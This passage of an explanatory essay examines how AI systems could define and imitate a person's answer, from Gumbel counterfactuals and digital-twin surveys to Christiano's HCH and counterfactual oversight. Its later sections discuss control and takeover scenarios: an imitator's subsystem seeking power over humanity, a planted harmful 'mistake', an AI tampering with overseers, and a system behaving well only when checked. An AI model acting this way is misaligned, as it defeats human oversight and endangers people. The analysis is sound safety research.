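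Researchers in machine learning often want a single figure instead of a range, and many of them get it from the Gumbel-max model. Each possible action receives a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the action with the highest score wins:

$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{i}\,\{\log p_i + g_i\}.$$

The random numbers $g_i$ come from the Gumbel distribution, so each action wins with probability $p_i$. For a counterfactual, we keep the random numbers fixed and change only the probabilities. Suppose that on some day the random numbers were 0.5 for approving and 1.1 for refusing.

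| | Score for approving | Score for refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | $\log 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.14$ | $\log 0.3 + 1.1 = -0.10$ | Approves |
| Letter | $\log 0.6 + 0.5 = -0.01$ | $\log 0.4 + 1.1 = 0.18$ | Refuses |

Changing from letter to phone raises the score for approving and lowers the score for refusing, so any noise that leads Mara to approve a letter also leads her to approve a call. Therefore $a$ is 0.6, and the answer about Tuesday is 0.86, the same as with the strictness equation.

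Oberst and Sontag proposed the model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. If action $i$ happened under the old circumstances, a different action $j$ could have happened under the new ones only if the change in circumstances multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$.

One of their examples shows the appeal of this. With Mara's options in place of their numbered categories, her probabilities are:

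| | Refuse | Approve | Postpone | Pass to deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Letter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simple mechanism lays the four options end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one that contains $U$. If she approved by phone, $U$ was between 0.25 and 0.5. With a letter instead of a phone call, that range falls under "postpone", so she would have postponed. If we swap the last two options on the line, she would have passed the request to her deputy instead, even though her policy is the same. Stability rules out the first result, which looks wrong because a letter makes her less likely to postpone and no less likely to approve.

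For two options, stability gives the same result as an older assumption called monotonicity, which here means that Mara never refuses a request by phone that she would have approved by letter. This is plausible if letters are just a slightly worse way to ask, but false if she has days when she can't stand the telephone. Oberst and Sontag state that data can't settle whether monotonicity holds, because every mechanism that reproduces the probabilities fits all the evidence equally well. Data can only rule out monotonicity in one direction, by showing which medium has the higher approval rate.

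### Replaying the noise in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat each draw as a Gumbel-max choice. They take a sentence the model has written, sample noise that would have produced it, alter the model, and run the altered model with the same noise. The result is meant to be the sentence the altered model would have written on that occasion.

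They used this to test whether supposedly precise edits to language models have side effects. One edit to GPT2-XL moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They tested each edit on 500 sentences generated from the openings of random Wikipedia articles, where it should have made almost no difference. The two factual edits, the Louvre one and another that moved koalas to New Zealand, changed the text by about 10–15%, measured by edit distance. Other methods changed it more. Training a different model, LLaMA3, further to follow instructions changed an Egyptian weightlifter in one sentence into a squash player.

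These experiments are good evidence that the edits affect more than their targets, because an edit that didn't change the probabilities wouldn't have changed the sentences either. The exact amount of change is less certain, since another mechanism with the same probabilities could have paired the sentences differently. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise isn't the only choice. They defend it partly by citing the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a person picks the option whose value, plus a random fluctuation, is highest. They describe this mainly as an appeal to precedent. For the model to work as a theory of Mara, the fluctuations would have to attach to "approve" and "refuse" and be the same for a letter as for a call, which is the point in dispute.

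Even though a computer program's random numbers really exist, replaying them after a different prompt may not give a true answer about what the program would have written. Beckers points out that a program may draw tokens by another method, such as using one pseudo-random number to pick from a fixed list. The replayed result could then depend on the order of the list, which nobody cares about. Beckers would rather ignore such details and run the model again on the new prompt.

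*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that, for a single token, the Gumbel method always makes the observed token more likely than a fresh run would. In Mara's case, it raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.86. Beckers regards this as a preference for closeness, which suits only some purposes. It can help in comparing two models, because sharing the noise reduces the number of samples needed. But it makes it harder to find a small change to a prompt that would have produced a very different output.

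### When the policy itself is missing

So far we have assumed that we know Mara's policy. On the night of the attack we don't, and this is a separate problem. The textbook definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(\text{shuts off} \mid \text{attack}) = \frac{P(\text{shuts off and attack})}{P(\text{attack})}.$$

If the attack has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A designer who defines Mara's policy by such ratios has therefore not defined it for that night. Mara may still have tendencies in that situation. We could treat her probability of shutting off the water in an attack as a basic fact about her rather than a ratio of two other probabilities, but then we need another way to find out what it is.

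More realistically, an attack always had some tiny probability but never happened. The ratio then has a value, but the logs don't constrain it. Two policies could match on every situation in the logs, yet in an attack one would shut off the water with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Both fit the logs equally well, and twenty more years of burst mains and faulty probes would not distinguish them.

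A trained system will produce a number anyway. A language model, for instance, has probabilities for the next token after any text, including text nobody has ever written. For an attack, the number depends on how the system generalises, such as whether it treats the attack more like the diesel spill or the false alarm. A structural causal model has the same weakness. We can always set the variable "attack" to "yes" and recompute, but the result depends on the equation somebody wrote for that case.

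A gap in the data can also be hard to notice. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a treatment policy on the rest. Patients could leave hospital only when all four vital signs, including glucose, were normal and treatment had stopped. Because the records showed only the other three signs, stopping treatment usually led to a quick discharge in the learned model. The new policy scored higher on standard estimates than the policy used to treat the patients, but it did worse in fresh simulations. The records included many cases with three normal signs but did not show which of them had dangerously low glucose.

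### Judging the past and acting now

The gap in individual counterfactuals matters when people judge past events. Suppose Tuesday's repair flooded a shop, and the owner argues that Mara approved it only because the contractor phoned. Oberst and Sontag mention that medical malpractice cases depend on a similar question, whether the injury would have happened "but for" the mistake. The probability that Mara would have refused if the contractor had sent a letter is between 0.14 and 0.57. The call probably made no difference under the strictness equation but probably did under the paperwork equation, so a court can't determine from her policy which is more likely.

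A system that has to answer the next letter doesn't need to know which equation is true. Both give a 0.6 probability of approval, so a system that matches Mara's policy will behave the same way in either case. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) similarly argues that doctors should choose treatments by their probable results, without considering what would have happened under the treatment they didn't give.

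Mueller and Pearl disagree and call a counterfactual approach "vital" for good decisions, because it can reveal that a treatment harms people who would have been fine without it. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that their example gives the counterfactual analysis extra data, and that the two approaches agree about harm when both use the same data. People can still build counterfactuals into their goals, for example by counting a death caused by treatment as worse than one that treatment fails to prevent. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that, in general, more patients die under policies chosen this way.

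If Mara's mood lasts all day instead of changing with each request, her approval of a call in the morning is evidence about how she will treat a letter in the afternoon. The waterworks system should then include what happened in the morning as part of the situation in her policy for the afternoon. This is still an ordinary forecast, and the logs can help with it because on some days she received both.

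The gap in the policy is the one that matters to a system that must act. If nothing fixes Mara's probability of shutting off the water in an attack, the system has no probability to match, but it must still do something with the valves. Oberst and Sontag assumed that any action missing from the records for a given state would kill the patient, and they checked that the learned policy never chose one. This precaution is sensible when the records contain a safer option. But on the night of the attack, no action has been tried in that situation, so the same assumption would rule out both shutting off the water and leaving it on.

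## How imitation proposals define the person's answer

The designers of the waterworks system could still give it a target for the night of the attack by defining what counts as Mara's answer. Several AI safety researchers have proposed definitions they could adapt. Most come from Paul Christiano, who began by representing the person as a mathematical object.

### A person as a program

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes a goal for an AI system that Christiano believed was the first to be both precise and not obviously terrible. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things.

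One way to do this uses an ordinary counterfactual. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests defining the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This inherits every difficulty with the word "would". The 2012 version replaces "would" with a program, roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect detailed data about someone's brain, for instance from brain scans.
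2. $H$ is a mathematical model of that brain, which the definition picks out by a brute-force search for a model that explains the data.
3. $T$ is an ideal computer with no limits on time or memory. The simulated person can use it to run any program, including simulations of other people and of the AI itself.
4. The simulated person reflects for as long as they like and then outputs a number, $U$. The AI tries to make $U$ as large as possible.

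The AI only needs to reason about this program's likely output, so nobody has to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares $U$ to the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute.

In a simpler version, the waterworks designers could fit a model to scans of Mara's brain, give it a description of the attack, and define her answer as whatever the model returns. If the model is deterministic, its output is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on chance or on a choice between closest worlds. So either "it would return 'shut off'" or "it would return something else" is true.

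But that fact is about the model. Two models could explain every scan equally well and still give different answers about the attack. The definition needs a rule for choosing between them, perhaps taking the simpler one, but the real Mara might not have answered as that model does. The designers have picked one of several ways to make "what Mara would do" precise. That may be a sensible way to get a target, but it doesn't show that there was already a fact about what Mara would do.

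The program might also never halt, in which case $U$ has no value. Someone with an unlimited computer could accidentally start a calculation that never ends. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano suggests stopping a calculation after, say, a million years. But he also wants the person to be able to run calculations of any length, so he can't apply the limit to everything.

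Even a definite $U$ may be useless to the AI. One critic in the same discussion imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the scans but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition would then begin with a search for the data that produce this hash, leaving $H$ and $U$ unchanged. People who knew where the hash came from could still guess that torture is probably bad according to $U$, but an AI with only the formal definition could not. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow people's ways of predicting each other, or ask them. His reply seems right in practice, but the AI would then need evidence about real people as well as the definition.

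Other commenters worried that the AI might do a great deal of damage before it had worked out much about $U$, while it was still gathering the resources to find out. The waterworks system has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it has to set the valves tonight.

### What the setting does to the person

A precise definition also has to specify the simulated person's environment. One commenter pointed out that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by creating a very pleasant workplace and some colleagues. The commenter objected that early decisions about this environment could affect all the later ones, so a tiny difference at the start might lead to a very different $U$.

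Christiano himself raised another difficulty, which is that anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer on their desk would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected this to change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter morally, so asking the question would alter the values it was supposed to reveal.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every choice about the model and its surroundings is a moral choice, even when it doesn't look like one. For example, designers might leave hunger out of the model because it makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about others' suffering, which is a reason to keep it. In making these choices, the designers are like someone choosing Franklin's teachers in the Benjamin Franklin example.

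None of this would matter if nearly everyone reached the same conclusions after thinking for long enough, because $U$ would then be stable across settings. The essay treats this as too uncertain to risk the future on. Such agreement would help even less with Mara, because the designers want her judgement as an engineer on a particular night, and she might lose most of that judgement over several centuries of philosophy.

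### Mara consulting copies of Mara

Christiano later proposed a process called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what she would do if asked them. The imitated person has the same kind of machine, and so on without end. Mara could use such a machine to split up the question about the attack. One imitated copy of her might work out how long the hospital's tanks will last, another might work out how fast the poison will spread, and each could ask further copies for help.

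In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano says that HCH is easy to specify very precisely, and calls it the best precise model he has of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one. We can test the claim about precision by writing the definition out. Let $M(q, F)$ be the answer that Mara would give to question $q$ if she had machine $F$. Then HCH is a machine that satisfies

$$\text{HCH}(q) = M(q, \text{HCH}) \quad \text{for every question } q.$$

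The equation is only as precise as $M$, an ordinary counterfactual about what Mara would say if she had a machine that nobody has built. $M$ doesn't specify the time of day, her mood or how long she has to think. The designers could take $M$ from a brain model like the 2012 one, but they would then have to defend that model too.

Even if they know $M$ completely, the equation can have more than one solution, or none. If Mara answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer, then "yes" and "no" both satisfy the equation. If she instead gives the opposite of the machine's answer, neither does.

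Probabilities solve only one of these problems. Let $p$ be the probability that HCH says yes. If Mara contradicts the machine, then $p = 1 - p$, so $p$ must be one half. If she repeats what it says, the equation is $p = p$, which any probability satisfies. An engineer who always wants a second opinion before deciding could easily fall into the habit of repeating the machine's answer.

A designer can fix this by counting levels. At level 0, Mara answers alone. At level $n$, she can consult only the machine from the level below:

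$$\text{HCH}_0(q) = M(q, \text{no machine}), \qquad \text{HCH}_n(q) = M(q, \text{HCH}_{n-1}).$$

Each level now has exactly one answer, provided $M$ always gives one. The designer's choice of $n$ can still matter, because the Mara who contradicts her machine changes her answer with every level we add. So once someone limits the levels, Christiano's claim holds for how the copies are connected, but HCH doesn't make the person at each desk any more definite.

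Since nobody can build a perfect imitation, Christiano also defines versions that people might build. In one, a prediction algorithm $P$ predicts what people would do if they could consult $P$'s own predictions. In another, a learning algorithm looks for outputs that would get a high score from people who can consult the same algorithm. A third uses the estimates of a prediction market. Each version always produces an answer, but that answer is a fact about the algorithm or the market, and it could differ from Mara's answer or be definite where she has none.

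Small errors can also accumulate. If each copy of Mara consults three others and this continues for five levels, there are $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363$ consultations. If each one independently has a 99.9% chance of matching what she would have said, the chance that they all match is about 70%. Many mismatches wouldn't affect the final decision, but one about the hospital's tanks might. Christiano says he doesn't know whether these versions would still reflect the person's judgement.

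### What people actually conclude

Christiano eventually moved away from hypothetical deliberation. His main concern about the 2012 definition was that an AI could be capable enough to acquire power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract computation. A smaller concern was that the definition relies on people very unlike any who exist, who might reach bad conclusions or at least different ones from ours.

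His alternative defines people's values by what they conclude in the real world. The AI keeps people safe, lets them think things over however they like, and helps them once they have made up their minds. Because people will actually reach conclusions, the definition doesn't need to rely on what they would have concluded in an imaginary room.

The difficulty is that the AI could then get a convenient conclusion by tampering with the people. Christiano's tentative solution is to ask people at short intervals, such as every hour, how much of their value was lost when they turned into the person they have become. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss in hour $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $V$ be the score that people finally give to the outcome, also from 0 to 1. Then

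$$U = V \prod_t (1 - \ell_t).$$

Suppose that in one hour out of 10,000, the AI replaces Mara with an obedient impostor. The loss for that hour is 1, so multiplying the hourly scores makes $U$ 0, whatever final score the impostor gives. Averaging the hourly scores instead would still give 0.9999. The multiplication penalizes the replacement only if whoever judges the loss can detect it.

This removes the imaginary setting and most of the worry about how it would change people, but some counterfactuals remain. An AI choosing between two plans has to consider what people would conclude under each, and they will live through only one. These conditionals are closer to forecasts, since both plans are still possible when the AI chooses. Even so, some of the futures it considers may be so unlikely that it has little idea how people would behave in them.

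Christiano acknowledges another problem that he doesn't know how to solve. People who grow wiser might realise that something went badly wrong in their past. If they report it, the AI will prefer a different future, in which they don't exist, so they may decide to keep quiet.

At the waterworks, this proposal amounts to calling Mara and doing what she says. That works very well if she picks up, so the system needs another definition of her answer only when it can't reach her.

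### When people notice that the supposition is unlikely

A person who works out that she is hypothetical has noticed something odd about her situation. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found a similar problem in real situations that almost never arise. Some of his ideas for controlling an AI depend on what would happen if an event with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ occurred. For example, the AI might have to predict what people would do if it failed to switch on, where the chance of failure is one in a million.

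The people in that situation know the odds too. They might decide that everything they believed about the world was wrong and behave wildly, or they might just feel embarrassed and switch the AI on again. In either case, the AI would base its behaviour on what people do when something has gone bizarrely wrong, which its designers did not intend.

Armstrong's remedy is to give people a more ordinary explanation. The "on" signal has to pass through two gates. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second nearly always does, blocking it with probability $\varepsilon$. If the AI doesn't switch on, people can't tell which gate was responsible. The AI can tell, and its target is what people do when the *second* gate blocks the signal. From the people's point of view, the probability that it was the first gate is

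$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,\varepsilon} \approx 1 - 99\,\varepsilon.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this is about 0.9999, so people behave as they would after a routine failure at the first gate. Since they expect such a failure once in a hundred attempts, they also have a reason to plan for it, perhaps by agreeing not to try again immediately.

This solution works well when the designers want to know how people behave on an ordinary day, though Armstrong notes that nobody should use it if the rare event is itself extremely dangerous. It changes what the people in the supposed situation believe, so that the counterfactual is about sensible people instead of astonished ones. It doesn't settle any claim that was indeterminate.

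The same method would go wrong for the attack. Suppose the waterworks holds realistic drills on 1% of nights, so that an alarm won't astonish Mara, and real attacks happen on one night in a million. When an alarm sounds, she should think there is only about a 0.0001 chance that it is real. Her response then shows how she behaves when she thinks she is in a drill. She may shut off the water calmly because she doesn't believe that any patient is in danger. If the designers tell her that the attack is real, she will be astonished again, but here her astonishment is part of what they want to know about.

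### Asking on randomly chosen occasions

Another approach is to ask the person for real, but only some of the time. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano says that this looks strange at first but applies more or less directly to the learning systems that people are likely to build. At the waterworks it could go like this:

1. A request arrives, and the system commits itself to an answer that nobody sees.
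2. A random number then determines whether the staff ring Mara. The chance is 2%.
3. If they ring, Mara decides, the staff carry out her decision, and the system learns from it.
4. If they don't, the staff carry out the system's answer.

The system must answer before anyone knows whether Mara will check that request, so it can't behave well only on the requests she checks. Hiding the system's answer from Mara prevents it from influencing hers. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) connects this to counterfactual oracles, AI systems that answer questions by predicting what would happen if nobody saw their answers. The oracle learns from randomly chosen occasions when nobody does see them.

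For an action $a$ and a situation $s$, the target is now an ordinary conditional probability:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{ the staff ask Mara}).$$

The random number doesn't depend on the request or on Mara's mood, so the requests she is asked about are a fair sample of the rest. If she approves 70% of a certain kind when asked, that is good evidence of how she would have answered the others of that kind. The designers can draw this inference without a theory of closest worlds. Because the staff act on her answers, she is making real decisions rather than giving opinions about imaginary ones.

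This can fail if, for example, Mara sees predictions about her from a neighbouring waterworks' system. Those predictions can influence her even when her own plant's system hides its answer, and the two systems could end up learning from each other's predictions. To prevent this, both would have to hide their answers on the same occasions.

Random queries determine her policy for situations that come up often, but not what she would have said about a particular request that nobody put to her. This gap affects Christiano's claim in *Human in the counterfactual loop* about a system that acts on an overseer's predicted response. He says that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a failure of the predictor or one that would also have occurred with human oversight.

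Suppose the system shuts off the water and a patient dies. If Mara would have left it on, the predictor was wrong about her. If she would have shut it off, the patient would have died under her supervision too. These cover every case only if one of the two counterfactuals is true, so the claim relies on conditional excluded middle. On Lewis's view, both are false if Mara leaves the water on in some of the closest worlds and shuts it off in others that are equally close. In that case, the predictor may have been exactly right to give each answer a probability of one half, and Mara's supervision might or might not have saved the patient.

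Rare situations are a bigger problem for the designers. If the plant makes 10,000 decisions a year, the staff call Mara about 200 times. A kind of request that makes up a tenth of the total will lead to about 20 calls, enough to estimate her approval rate to within roughly ten percentage points. An emergency that happens once a year has only a 2% chance of leading to a call. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one call about such an emergency is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about a third, and an attack that never happens leads to no calls.

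The chance of a call doesn't have to be the same for every request, though. It can depend on anything in the system's description of the situation without biasing the estimate for that situation. So the designers could ring Mara for 2% of routine repairs and for every suspected attack. If she answers the telephone during a suspected attack, her response is no longer counterfactual, and the system doesn't have to predict it. If she doesn't answer, the system still has to generalise from her responses to burst mains and diesel spills.

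### What an imitator would not do

Perhaps the designers can be confident that the system won't do anything monstrous, even if they can't define Mara's answer for every situation. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar idea when they argue that a good imitator would not wipe out humanity.

Their argument doesn't require a determinate fact about what anyone would do instead. It's enough that the terrible act is very improbable on every reasonable reading of the question. Let $\mu_r(B \mid s)$ be the probability that Mara does some terrible thing $B$ in situation $s$, on reading $r$, and let $\pi(B \mid s)$ be the probability that the system does it. If $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of actions in $s$, then

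$$\pi(B \mid s) \le \mu_r(B \mid s) + \delta.$$

The designers don't have to know which reading the system has learned, as long as what it learned is close to one of them and $B$ is improbable on all of them. The inequality holds even if, as Hájek might say, "Mara would not have added poison" is false because there is a minute chance that she would have.

The weak point is $\delta$. Suppose Mara's chance of adding poison is below one in a billion on every reading, but the system's policy differs from hers by up to $\delta = 0.01$. The inequality then allows the system about a 0.01 chance of adding poison, which no water company would accept. To get a useful guarantee, the designers need a reason to think that the system's mistakes will be minor, like approving a repair that Mara would have postponed, rather than catastrophic, like adding poison.

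Cohen and Hutter think training supplies such a reason, because a catastrophic mistake is so obviously a failure of imitation. Most of their paper answers six arguments to the contrary. According to one, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, predicting well requires choosing what to think about. A part of the system that makes these choices would have accurate prediction as its goal. The argument goes that it would try to take control of humanity, since most goals are easier to achieve with that control.

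They reply that this part would have no reason to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Until now, those choices have affected only a calculation inside a computer, and a model that covers only that calculation explains all its past experience. A model that also covers effects on the Earth has to be more complicated, because it must include the consequences of actions that nobody has taken, which even a complete description of the actual Earth doesn't contain. By Occam's razor, the system should prefer the simpler model. They add that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which gives less reason to seize power than a long-term one.

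Another argument comes from Christiano, who considers it only possibly correct. A predictor might model its data as an imitation of human behaviour, broadcast by intelligent beings somewhere who plan to insert a harmful "mistake" at a crucial moment. The predictor would then reproduce the mistake. Cohen and Hutter answer that if these beings choose which world to imitate from some range of important worlds, a simpler hypothesis is that the data come directly from a world in that range.

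Both replies use simplicity to choose between explanations that fit the past equally well but lead to different behaviour later. A definition based on brain scans might choose a model of Mara in the same way. This is reasonable and makes these particular stories less likely, but it depends on trained systems actually favouring the explanations that people would count as simple.

The probability of a terrible act also has to be low on every reading the designers allow. "No human has ever gained total control over humanity" is strong evidence about people with ordinary powers, partly because none of them could have done it. It is weaker evidence about Mara with an unlimited computer and several centuries to think, or about thousands of copies of her consulting one another. The argument is much stronger for an imitation of one engineer answering one telephone call.

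## Checking answers against the person

One way to test how closely a system matches a person is to ask both the same questions and compare their answers. At the waterworks, the designers can do this for routine repairs, as long as Mara is willing to answer. Nobody can do it for Benjamin Franklin or for a patient in a coma, although researchers can test how well relatives predict the choices of people who are still competent.

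### Survey respondents and their digital twins

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Researchers create a "digital twin" by giving a language model a great deal of information about one person, then have it answer new questions as that person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset for testing these twins. Early in 2025 they surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions about personality, politics, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, along with some classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

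The researchers held back each person's answers to 88 questions from the experiments and the pricing study. They gave the model GPT-4.1-mini everything else that person had said, and it predicted the missing answers. In the fourth wave, at least two weeks later, the same people answered those 88 questions again.

A yes-or-no prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a numerical answer, the score depends on how far off the twin is:

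$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of possible answers}}.$$

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1 - 1/6$, or about 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 0.717. When the researchers scored people's second answers against their first, the average was 0.817. Dividing 0.717 by 0.817 gives the twins a relative accuracy of 0.88.

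The reason for dividing is that a twin can't be expected to predict an answer reliably if the person would give a different one two weeks later. But the ratio makes the twins look better than they are. Random guessing scores 0.592, which becomes 0.72 after the same division. If we count random guessing as 0 and people's own consistency as 1, the twins score

$$\frac{0.717 - 0.592}{0.817 - 0.592} \approx 0.56.$$

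When the goal is to imitate a person, dividing can also give a crude system a better score than a perfect copy. Suppose Mara approves a certain kind of request with probability 0.7, independently each time. If we ask her twice, her answers agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A perfect copy of her policy also agrees with her 58% of the time, so its ratio is 1. But a system that always approves agrees with her 70% of the time, so its ratio is $0.70/0.58 \approx 1.21$.

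To test whether a system has learned her policy, the designers should have it give a probability that she will approve, then penalise it by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and what she does (1 for approving, 0 for refusing). If she approves 70% of the time, a system that always gives 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, and one that always gives 1 has an average penalty of 0.30.

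When someone gives a different answer the second time, we also don't know why. They may have changed their mind, misread the question, or never had a settled answer. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that, across 68 questions from the same dataset, the ones people answered inconsistently also tended to be harder for the model (a rank correlation of 0.64). It suggests that ambiguous questions cause both problems. For some of these questions, the person may have no settled answer for a twin to predict, but we can't tell which ones from a retest.

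### How much the personal details help

Random guessing is easy to beat, so a better comparison is a model that predicts from how people generally answer, without any information about this person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample back for 19 new studies, with 164 preregistered outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation.

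| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Once the model had the demographic facts, the hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2, which is weak. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others on a question have twins who also score higher. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given full information might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still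 off by one point for each.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall.

More recent work is more encouraging about some questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The percentages of exact matches were:

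| Method | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

So information about the individual closed about two-thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. The fullest simulations also matched the person's answers more often (73%) than those of a simulation given no information about them (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

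An earlier version of this study became well known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was relative accuracy, not raw agreement. On the current figures, the fullest simulation would have a relative accuracy of 0.92, and giving everyone the most common answer would score 0.75.

For correlations, Park and colleagues use a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced, which allows for inconsistency on both sides:

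$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{person's consistency} \times \text{simulation's consistency}}}.$$

On questions with ordered answers, this correction raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how closely the two sets of answers would match if neither varied from one occasion to the next. The correction is reasonable if the variation is just error. But if Mara's uncertainty is part of her policy, the correction removes variation that the system should imitate.

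The personal details didn't help predict people's decisions involving real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for those with the most personal detail. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the decisions. A system that has to imitate Mara's decisions may therefore do poorly even if it knows a lot about what she says.

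In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation for why models miss what is particular to individuals. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one person in the European Social Survey, and estimated the typical answer for people with the same profile. The models' answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but with the actual person's answers at only 0.28 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.44. A twin of Mara built this way would therefore be more like a typical engineer with her background than Mara is.

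Running the model again doesn't recover what a profile leaves out about a person. Suchecki and Florès found that variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in human answers that a profile leaves unexplained.

A set of twins can still get averages right. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain that we could shuffle the twins' answers at random among the people without changing the average, although we would then learn nothing from them about any individual. Accurate averages may be enough for a company that wants to know what its customers think, but the waterworks needs to know about one engineer.

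### From tested questions to new ones

Suppose the waterworks system passes every test on routine repairs. What follows about the attack? Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, gives a formula for this kind of step. If $e$ is the twin's error under conditions where we can check it, and $g$ is a penalty for extrapolating to new ones, then

$$\text{error under the new conditions} \le e + g.$$

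Testing can make us confident that $e$ is small, but it doesn't measure $g$. Laudy expects $g$ to be small when the conditions are similar, like two doses of one drug, and possibly large when the new condition is unlike anything in the training data. The assumption that $g$ is small can "fail silently", because the twin will produce an answer whether or not $g$ is small.

Comparing studies suggests that extrapolation matters, although the studies also used different people and models. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the survey. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' new studies. The questions in the General Social Survey test were also fairly close to the material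 the model was given. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that its method for selecting evidence about a person worked for new people and new products in the pricing task, but does not claim that the method works for other kinds of question. Success on a familiar question can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins would stick with a preselected option, as people tend to. The twins did so in a well-known published version of the experiment but not in a new version, probably because the model had learned the published result in training.

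Participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey imagined a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% in five other models. Many people are reluctant to cause harm by acting, even to prevent a greater harm. Mara would face a similar choice during the attack if shutting off the water to save the town from poison endangered patients. A system that has learned to compare expected deaths might shut off the water when she would have hesitated.

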